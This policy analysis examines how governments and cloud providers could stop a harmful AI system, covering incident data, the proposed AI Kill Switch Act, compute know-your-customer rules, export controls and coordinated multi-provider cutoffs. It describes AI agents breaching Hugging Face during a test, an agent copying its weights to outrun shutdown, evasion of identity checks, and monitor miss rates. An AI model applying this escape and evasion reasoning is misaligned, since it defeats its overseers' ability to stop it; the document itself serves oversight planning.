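The figure of seven in forty makes AI law look a little emptier than it is. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws about companion chatbots, which Perez's table groups in a single row. Counting them once would give seven in 28. The forty also include voluntary standards and company policies, which couldn't contain a legal duty. Perez left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and says his list is probably incomplete. Still, the main point for cloud providers is that nothing on the list covers their servers or the chips in them.

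The main US order on advanced AI, signed in June 2026, expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement for new models and doesn't give anyone the power to halt a running one. A government may still use another law, as the US did with export controls when Anthropic withdrew two models that month.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. He developed coding rules from 80 of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then applied the rules to the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had set in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving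 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Cutoffs by platforms and cloud providers made up about 14% of the stops and under 3% of all the incidents. The shares for cloud providers alone may be much smaller, because the category also includes platforms such as social networks and app stores.

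Perez asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents that had none. In 340, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agents, technology was missing more often than legal authority, in 30 of 35 cases.

The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five harmful AI systems keep running, because the database collects failures and is less likely to include a system that someone stopped quietly before it did damage. The rules also counted a system as not stopped if it was withdrawn after the harm was over. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, and the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez's data counts this as an incident that nothing stopped.

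The split between legal and technical gaps is weaker evidence. The two models chose the same answer in 80% of incidents when asked what had stopped the system, but in only 60% when asked whether a stop was possible. Perez also classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by rule, which raised the legal share. He acknowledges, however, that reliably screening for them isn't technically feasible. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

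The data's biggest limitation for judging cloud cutoffs is that they include few software agents, the kind of AI most likely to run in somebody else's data centre. Of the 30 agent cases where the technology to stop the agent was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to show whether cutting off a cloud account would have worked, or how often anyone considered it.

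### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the US government order an AI company to stop a running system. Perez calls it the first American proposal to do this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
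- It offers the system to others, for example through an API.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days.

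The Secretary could order any of the four steps after finding that a "covered incident" had happened. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Even without casualties, an incident would be covered if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that its developer and operator didn't intend.

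A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill doesn't cover incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the case its supporters have most in mind. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that hacks by AI agents made the bill urgent (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal OpenAI test. The government could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agents left the test environment, since the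 bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled setting. The company could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. The bill would be better if Congress settled this in the text.

The bill also does little about cloud providers. A provider that only rents out machines wouldn't be covered, because it doesn't operate the AI system. Microsoft might be covered, but as a seller of OpenAI models. The Secretary's order would go to the company that operates the system. If a thief copied the weights and ran them under another name, the bill wouldn't let the Secretary order the thief's cloud provider to close the account.

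Perez also points out that the bill doesn't mention the servers, the accelerators or the power supply, doesn't say in what order companies should take the four steps, and has no rules for deciding when a system may start again. The Secretary would, however, have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered the same risk.

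The bill was still in a House subcommittee in early October 2026, with Moran as its only cosponsor. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Perez proposes a law under which a government agency could order cloud providers to interrupt a particular AI system to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons, limit the effect on other customers, and set conditions for restarting the system. Each order would expire after a short time unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. The affected companies could ask for a quick review.

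Such a law would remove the provider's excuse for waiting, and a provider that obeyed an order could hardly be accused of acting to protect its own investments or products. The agency might still not know whose account to close, which was the problem Hugging Face had in July.

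## Know-your-customer rules for computing power

A cloud provider can't close an AI system's account until it knows which account the system is using. The victim of an attack usually sees only network addresses. If an address belongs to a cloud provider, the provider can check which customer was using it at the time and close that account. But the provider may know very little about the customer. Someone who signed up with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card can open another account the same day, and the provider may not notice that it is the same person.

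Know-your-customer (KYC) duties are the usual proposal for dealing with this. Under such rules, banks must already verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer is doing, before and during service. A cloud provider that did the same could close all of a customer's accounts together, refuse to open new ones and tell investigators whom to look for.

The checks might also stop an AI system from renting machines for itself. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) consider a model that behaves like a computer worm and looks for more compute so that it can copy itself. They want providers to verify that whoever rents compute is a legitimate legal entity. An AI system has no passport or company registration, so it would have to forge or steal one, or find a person willing to help.

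### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim want the US government to make compute providers carry out bank-style checks on their largest AI customers. The government would set a threshold, measured in the total number of operations a customer's project uses, and the checks would apply to anyone about to cross it. The provider would have to:

- collect the company's registration details and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least 25% of it), and check them against government registries
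- ask in general terms what the compute is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets it
- watch for use that doesn't fit the answer, such as training by a customer who claimed to be running a finished model
- report "high-risk" customers to the government, for example if nobody can tell where their money comes from
- keep records of the customers it accepted and refused

The government could then tell providers to turn certain customers away.

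Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold of roughly the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly, partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

Banking history shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators didn't enforce the rule that banks report large transactions, and few did. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also learned to split large sums into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime.

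Compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, by one estimate that Egan and Heim cite. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. That expectation depends on keeping the computing threshold for the rules high.

### What billing data can show

In 2024, Heim and colleagues set out four roles for compute providers:

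- **Securer:** protects models and customers' data from theft.
- **Record keeper:** keeps basic information about who uses how much compute.
- **Verifier:** checks customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they have reported.
- **Enforcer:** limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. One example in the paper is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

A provider can do much of the record keeping and some of the verification with data it already collects for billing. It charges by the chip-hour and knows each chip's speed, so it can estimate how many operations a customer has performed.

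Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, and each can do 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second. Running at full speed throughout, they would do about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Real workloads spend a lot of time waiting for data, and at 30% utilisation the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25. The provider may not know the exact utilisation, but it knows the customer can't have exceeded the full-speed figure.

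The same records help to distinguish training from inference. Training spreads one job over thousands of accelerators, which need very fast connections because they constantly exchange results. They tend to run steadily for weeks. Inference can run on many small, independent groups of accelerators, and demand rises and falls with the number of users. A customer running 10,000 closely connected accelerators day and night for three months is probably training a model. If those accelerators were in groups of eight and busiest during office hours, the customer would more likely be serving a model to users.

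Egan and Heim suggest starting with this kind of information, since customers normally specify the type of cluster and its networking when they order. They are cautious about how much it can show, because training and inference can both use a great deal of compute. Recent training methods make the two even harder to tell apart. Developers often have a model generate huge numbers of answers and then train it on the best ones, so part of a training run looks like inference. A customer could also disguise a job, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems.

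Heim and colleagues acknowledge that billing data can't show what a model learned from or whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities.

### US rules on foreign customers

As of December 2026, the US has no general rule requiring cloud providers to verify who rents accelerators from them. Trade sanctions bar them from serving certain people and companies, and a new export rule covers some overseas data centres. The government has been trying to go further since 2021.

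President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to combat hacking. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US providers of rented servers and storage verify the identity of their foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty for providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models.

Commerce combined the two in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published in January 2024. The duties would also have applied to foreign resellers of US cloud services, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

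The draft also came close to letting the government order a cutoff. Commerce could have blocked a customer's use of cloud services, or set conditions on it, if it believed the customer might use them for malicious cyber activity (Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* describes this power). That would have covered an AI agent that was breaking into computers, if the account belonged to a foreigner.

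i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the draft rule did not coherently define the services it covered and gave too little guidance on what a good identity check would involve. It also objected that the definition of a provider did not account for which companies have access to customer information. This last objection is serious because a company that sells servers through a partner may never learn the end customer's name.

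The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, the latest step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, removing the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order is still in force, and a March 2026 Federal Register notice extended the national emergency behind it for another year, so Commerce could presumably still finalize the identity-check rule without asking Congress.

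### SB 1047 and the operators of large clusters

California's SB 1047 would have applied to domestic customers too. It covered anyone operating a computing cluster with a maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 accelerators of the kind in the example above. The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which in most cases meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

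The operator would have had to find out who the customer was and why it wanted the compute, assess whether it planned to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models. This was an unusually direct attempt to make account closure a legal requirement, although it would have required only the ability to shut customers down and didn't say when operators must do so.

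Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The AI safety law that California passed the following year, SB 53, regulates developers and doesn't include the bill's duties for operators of computing clusters.

### Renting chips that the US won't sell

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American accelerators, but for years those companies could rent them in other countries. According to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, INF Tech of Shanghai got access to about 2,300 Nvidia accelerators in Indonesia under a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

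Congress has tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips as it does exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

BIS then acted without the new law. Its rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo access to a large amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

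"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 H100 accelerators, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt if the company files the required notice.

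According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires chip suppliers to obtain and keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping anything. Suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking, because "knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

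Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one face future export restrictions. In effect, the US is threatening foreign providers' supply of chips to make them close certain customers' accounts.

It isn't clear that BIS has the authority to do this. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). BIS now says that its rules have prohibited renting computing capacity to Chinese companies since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, since companies had good reason to think the rentals were legal. A data centre challenging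 the rule in court would have plenty of arguments.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a push from both parties in Congress to put chip restrictions into the annual defence bill. One candidate for inclusion, a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

Even if the rule survives, it would rarely help to stop a dangerous AI system, because it restricts customers based on where they come from. If a French company's agent began emptying people's bank accounts from a data centre in Malaysia, the data centre could keep serving the company without breaking the rule.

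### Why training thresholds miss small deployments

Most of these schemes apply only to very large customers. Suppose an agent has escaped its owner's control and is running a stolen model on 64 rented accelerators. Each can do 10^15 operations a second, and on average they run at 30% of that speed.

- Together they do 64 × 10^15 × 0.3, or about 1.9 × 10^16 operations a second.
- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so they do about 6 × 10^23 operations a year.

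The agent would take about 165 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, even if inference counted towards the total. At 100% utilisation it would still take about 50 years. To cross the threshold in a year at 30% utilisation, a customer would need more than 10,000 accelerators.

Even 64 accelerators are enough to be dangerous, because they would fill eight ordinary AI servers, which can run several copies of a large model. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, they would cost about $1.1 million a year, which a successful fraud could pay for.

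| Measure | Customers it covers | Size that triggers it | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover the 64 accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Developers of the largest models | About the compute used to train GPT-4 | Proposal | No |
| Commerce's 2024 draft rule | Foreign customers of US providers and their resellers | None for identity checks; large training runs for reports | Apparently never finalised | Identity check only, if the customer is foreign |
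| SB 1047 | Customers of very large clusters | Enough compute to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Vetoed | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | BIS would decide | Passed the House only | Depends on BIS |
| BIS remote-access rule | Companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries | About 750 H100s | In force | No |

Egan and Heim chose their size threshold to give early warning of powerful new models, and they left the question of inference open. Newsom cited SB 1047's focus on the largest models as a reason for vetoing it, arguing that smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

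Any threshold low enough to cover the 64 accelerators would also cover far more customers, including university laboratories, start-ups and ordinary companies. Egan and Heim warn that monitoring every AI model would produce too much information to be useful.

A better approach for stopping a running system would require every customer renting more than a few accelerators to prove its identity, and only the largest to explain their projects. Commerce's 2024 draft rule would have done something similar for foreign customers. To close the right account, a provider needs the customer's name much more than a count of operations. If a rule must have a size threshold, it would do better to count the accelerators a customer rents at one time, as BIS now does, but set the threshold much lower than 750.

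### How customers get past identity checks

A cloud provider that sells through a reseller may have verified the reseller but not the person using the machines. If an AI agent in the reseller's account starts attacking other computers, the provider can wait for the reseller to identify the customer responsible, or close the whole account and cut off innocent customers too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them a right to that information.

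The case of Megaspeed shows how long it can take to act against a middleman. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms, until 23 November 2026.

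Nvidia has also begun vetting buyers based on who their customers are. It says it will no longer sell AI chips to companies that rent more than half of their accelerators to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A cloud company could stay under that limit and still have many Chinese customers.

A front company that is properly registered and has a real director can pass every check while acting for somebody else. Banks have struggled with this for decades. Egan and Heim pointed to a US rule, due to start in January 2024, that would make companies tell the Treasury who really controls them. The Treasury exempted US companies from it in March 2025, so a cloud provider can't count on the government to have that information.

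A developer could spread a training run over several accounts or providers to keep each part below the threshold, just as bank customers split large deposits. Each provider would see only a modest customer. The owner of a small deployment such as the 64 accelerators wouldn't need to do this, but might still use several providers so that losing one account wouldn't stop the deployment.

If an intruder takes over a customer's account, the provider's identity records describe the owner, not the person using the account. The records are still useful, since the provider can phone the owner and ask about the new machines. Changes in use can also reveal an intruder. For example, a bakery that has rented one small server for years is unlikely to suddenly need 64 accelerators. But closing the account would take down the bakery's website, and the intruder may have other stolen accounts.

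Evasion works best where checks are weakest, and smaller GPU clouds vary widely in how carefully they check customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to counter evasion, though US competition law may limit how much rivals can tell one another.

### The privacy objection

Cloud customers store medical records, trade secrets and private messages on a provider's machines and rely on the provider not to look. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to read the customer's data. Egan and Heim expect the industry to react strongly to any rule that seriously weakens this privacy. They compare such a reaction with the 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple's help unlocking an iPhone.

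Overseas customers also worry because the reports would go to the US government. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, particularly to public bodies. If customers moved to providers in countries with looser rules, the US would know less about them than it does now.

Supporters of KYC reply that the provider wouldn't need to open anyone's files, because it already knows how many chip-hours a customer bought and how the machines are connected. Companies also give their banks most of the identity documents that Egan and Heim's scheme calls for. This reply is convincing in the case of a few very large developers, since a company that spends $50 million on compute can hardly expect to be anonymous to its provider.

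The case for identity checks is much weaker for small customers, who matter most for stopping a running system. If the rule covered everyone, a student would have to hand over a passport to rent an accelerator for a weekend. Providers would accumulate large stores of identity documents that thieves would want. Some people, such as dissidents, have good reasons to keep their names from a foreign company. Exempting customers who rent only a few accelerators would therefore be better than checking everyone, even though a careful criminal could stay below the limit at several providers.

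Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing can eventually help with oversight as well. A customer could prove one fact about its work, such as having run a required safety test, without revealing anything else. This needs more research, and it would work only with customers who choose to take part, which a thief running a stolen model wouldn't do.

Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't reveal what the customer is doing, as Microsoft's dispute over the Israeli military unit showed. Providers could look for harmful uses by reading customers' data, but that would be much more intrusive than checking a passport. If a victim complains, the provider can instead match the reported network address to a verified customer. But an agent quietly copying itself to new machines might harm nobody for weeks, in which case no one would complain.

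## Cutting off one AI system at several cloud providers at once

An agent that secretly copies itself to new machines may rent them from several companies. Closing its account at one company would leave the copies at the others running, and the agent might take the closure as a sign that more will follow. Stopping it completely would require every company hosting it to cut it off before it could replace the machines it had lost.

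Cloud providers don't yet seem to have simultaneously cut off an AI system that was trying to stay online. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 come closest. In one, a developer withdrew its own models from several clouds in an evening. In the other, a company fought off hundreds of AI agents without knowing whose they were.

### The steps of a joint cutoff

| Step | What has to happen |
|---|---|
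| Detect | Someone notices the harm |
| Attribute | Someone works out that an AI system is causing it, and who runs that system |
| Identify the accounts | Each provider finds the customers whose machines belong to the system |
| Notify | The providers involved get the evidence and agree a time |
| Act together | They all suspend the accounts at that time |
| Confirm | They check that the machines are off, and the victims check that the harm has stopped |
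| Block return | Providers refuse new accounts, and other companies cancel passwords the agent holds |

A provider that traces a victim's complaint to an AI agent's account can't see the agent's machines at other companies. Network traffic logs might help, because if the agent's servers at two providers exchange data, each provider can see the other provider's addresses without reading any files.

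It is hard to confirm that an agent has been stopped, because one that has gone quiet may only be waiting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising it, which means removing the threat for good. A contained system could leave inactive copies on other devices and restart once people relax the restrictions, so Gruetzemacher argues that responders must neutralise it before they lift containment. His framework is untested and deals only with catastrophes, but the same problem would arise with a small fraud.

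### An example with 100 servers

Suppose an agent runs on 100 servers. It rents 60 from provider A and 30 from provider B, and a company acting for it owns the other 10. Each server holds a full one-terabyte copy of the model's weights and can run the model by itself.

If provider A closes the agent's account, 40 servers keep running. If provider B also closes the agent's account, 10 remain. Neither provider can shut down those 10, so someone would have to get the police to seize them or persuade a utility or network carrier to disconnect them.

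Losing 90 servers would still help. An agent that was sending fraudulent emails as fast as it could would send about a tenth as many. But the ten remaining servers hold everything the agent needs to rebuild, and copying the weights doesn't take long:

- One terabyte is 8 trillion bits.
- A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second.
- The copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If the agent already has an account at a third provider, and each server sends the weights to one new server at a time, ten servers would become 20 after 13 minutes, 40 after 27, 80 after 40 and 160 after 53. The agent would be back above its original size in less than an hour.

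That estimate is close to the fastest possible, since it assumes that every server has a fast link, the third provider has enough free accelerators and the agent can pay for them. On a one-gigabit link, each copy would take more than two hours. A provider with sensible limits on new customers would slow the agent much more than the network would.

Timing matters even if the agent has no servers of its own. Suppose it has only the 90 rented servers and no other copy of its weights. If A and B suspend it at the same moment, it stops and cannot restart elsewhere. If A acts at noon and B at 12:15, the servers at B have time to send the weights somewhere else. They could send the agent's program and passwords, which are much smaller files, in seconds.

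A provider that was running late could block the machines' network connections first and shut the machines down afterwards. The block would stop the copying, and it would be easier to undo than a shutdown if the provider had the wrong customer.

### Why more providers mean worse odds

Suppose ten providers each host part of an agent, and each has a 90% chance of acting in time. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten act in time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

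| Number of providers | All act in time, if each is 90% reliable | All act in time, if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

Providers would not act independently, because they would all be responding to the same warning. A clear warning would probably get most of them to act, and a vague one might leave most of them waiting. All ten are therefore more likely to succeed than if they acted independently, but nearly all of them are also more likely to fail.

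The calculation also counts nine successes out of ten as a failure, which is sometimes too strict. The chance that at least nine providers act in time is about 74%. If the tenth hosts two servers, the harm may fall enough for investigators to deal with those two separately. But if the aim is to leave no running copy of the weights, all ten providers must act.

90% is much too optimistic for some providers. A single host that ignores complaints, or that no cooperating government can reach, brings the chance of complete success close to zero, however reliable the others are.

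### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Customers could use Fable through Anthropic or through resellers, including the big cloud providers.

The US directive against both models arrived on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time it arrived, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the hours before and after. Two outage-tracking websites, Pingoru and IsDown, kept copies of the companies' status notices. The times below are US Eastern.

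| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Amazon tells officials that it has found a way past Fable's safeguards |
| Friday, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the written directive |
| About 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to remove both models for all users in all regions |
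| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable |
| Saturday, 4:25 am | Netlify, a web-hosting company, posts that its customers' requests to Fable are failing |

The time of Anthropic's notice is slightly uncertain because IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) doesn't give a time zone. The table treats it as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) because IsDown lists the same time for Amazon's notice as Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which uses UTC.

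Anthropic issued its notice about three and a half hours after the written directive, and Amazon issued its own about four hours after the directive. The withdrawal was complete less than five hours after the directive and about nine hours after the 1 pm phone call.

The companies that resold the models had little to decide. Amazon removed the two models from Bedrock, its service for hosted models, and kept Anthropic's other models running. GitHub suspended Fable throughout its Copilot programming tools the same day (GitHub 2026). Netlify's customers lost the model because Anthropic had stopped answering requests for it (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). Google Cloud and Microsoft evidently removed it too, since GovConWire later reported that work was under way to restore it on both and on AWS.

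Restoring access took much longer than removing it. The government first let Anthropic return Mythos to certain US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method Amazon had found. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable was available worldwide again.

This was about as easy as a cutoff across several clouds can be. Everyone knew who ran the models, and Anthropic could tell its resellers to stop. The models did nothing to stay online, and nobody had to find or delete a hidden copy of the weights. Even so, between the directive and Amazon's notice, a 10-gigabit-per-second link could have transferred the one-terabyte file in the example about 18 times.

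A stolen model would have no cooperative owner to ask every provider to cut it off, so investigators would have to find each provider and persuade it separately.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. But blocking an attacker from one company's systems doesn't switch off the attacker's machines, so OpenAI's agents could in principle have moved on to another target.

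It took four more days to establish whose agents they were. OpenAI, which had records of what its agents had been doing, identified them as its own and then didn't need a cloud provider to find them. If the agents had belonged to a criminal, nobody with those records would have had a reason to come forward.

OpenAI's first public account was also incomplete. According to Perez, it described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Fuller reports established five weeks later, on 26 August, that about 700 agents had taken part. Anyone trying to close the attackers' accounts in July could have known the right company and still looked for too few machines.

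OpenAI has since added an AI monitor that reads the reasoning its agents write out as they work and alerts staff to anything dangerous, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

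That claim is hard to assess, because OpenAI designed the system after learning what the attack looked like. Anthropic's results for its own monitor are less reassuring. In a test of 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times, the monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Outsiders will therefore sometimes be the first to notice that an agent is causing harm, as Hugging Face was.

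### When nobody knows who is responsible

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how a government might respond to an attack if it had to act before knowing the source. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the president's most senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

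The participants wanted to respond very differently depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, and some of the responses were incompatible. A government that blamed another country might retaliate or negotiate, while one that blamed a rogue AI would want that country's help in shutting down machines there. Threatening that country first would make its help harder to get.

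Many participants thought current capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response to a real rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That conclusion depends heavily on the scenario, in which the agents had already spread very widely, and applies less to an agent caught early on 100 servers. Participants also asked for faster technical analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before a crisis.

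*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an earlier RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no agreed definition of loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Without a shared threshold, one provider might suspend an account when an agent first copied itself without permission, while another might wait until somebody lost money, so the two would probably not act at the same time.

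Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, and that developers practise their escalation procedures. They also want governments to share information better, including by tracking where computing resources are. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In the example, earlier detection would mean finding the agent when it had ten servers instead of 100.

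### Sharing information without breaking competition law

Existing laws on reporting AI incidents are too slow for a joint cutoff, and the reports go to the wrong people. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will normally be 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. EU deadlines range from two to 15 days.

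The reports go to public offices, and none of these laws requires anyone to pass them to a cloud provider. Perez notes that neither state law specifies what the office should do with a report. The EU's AI Act specifies who must inform whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

Providers could set up a faster channel themselves, with a contact at each company who can suspend accounts at any hour. A useful warning would include:

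- the network addresses involved and the times they were active
- payment details or company names that might link accounts
- the evidence of harm
- the proposed time for acting

Competition law complicates the last item. American and European law both restrict agreements between rivals, and an agreement among the biggest cloud providers to refuse the same customer could fall under those rules. The judge in Parler's case saw no evidence that AWS and Twitter had acted together, but in a joint cutoff the providers' messages to each other would be such evidence.

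The providers would have a good defence if they suspended an agent that was robbing people. Their defence would be weaker if the customer was an AI developer that competed with them, especially if Google, Microsoft and Amazon all cut it off on the same day.

Providers can reduce this risk by sharing facts and leaving each company to decide under its own contract. One provider can tell another that an address in its network is attacking a bank, without suggesting that they both ban the customer. This is safer legally but less coordinated, because a company deciding on its own may take an extra hour.

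A government order to all the providers would probably work better, because they would have the same deadline and less need to agree anything among themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't provide for such an order, because its orders would go to the company operating the AI system.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose ten providers have a million customers between them, and ten of those customers are hosting parts of a dangerous agent. A monitor that flags all ten, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other customers, produces about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. Suspending every flagged customer would disrupt about a hundred innocent customers for each one hosting part of the agent.

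The usual protection against a provider's mistake is a backup at another company, like the one UniSuper used to recover. A joint cutoff based on mistaken evidence would also block access to that backup, so providers should want stronger evidence for a joint cutoff than for suspending a single account.

Providers also have to decide what to do while they are still checking an alarm. OpenAI's rule is to pause unless someone shows that the alarm is false. This suits a company dealing with its own agents, because most of the harm from a mistake falls on the company itself. If a cloud provider applied the same rule to a hospital's account, the harm would fall on others. However, 30 minutes is long enough for the 10-gigabit link in the earlier example to carry the weights twice. Blocking only a suspect machine's outgoing connections during the check would be a reasonable compromise, although it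 would still break many legitimate services.

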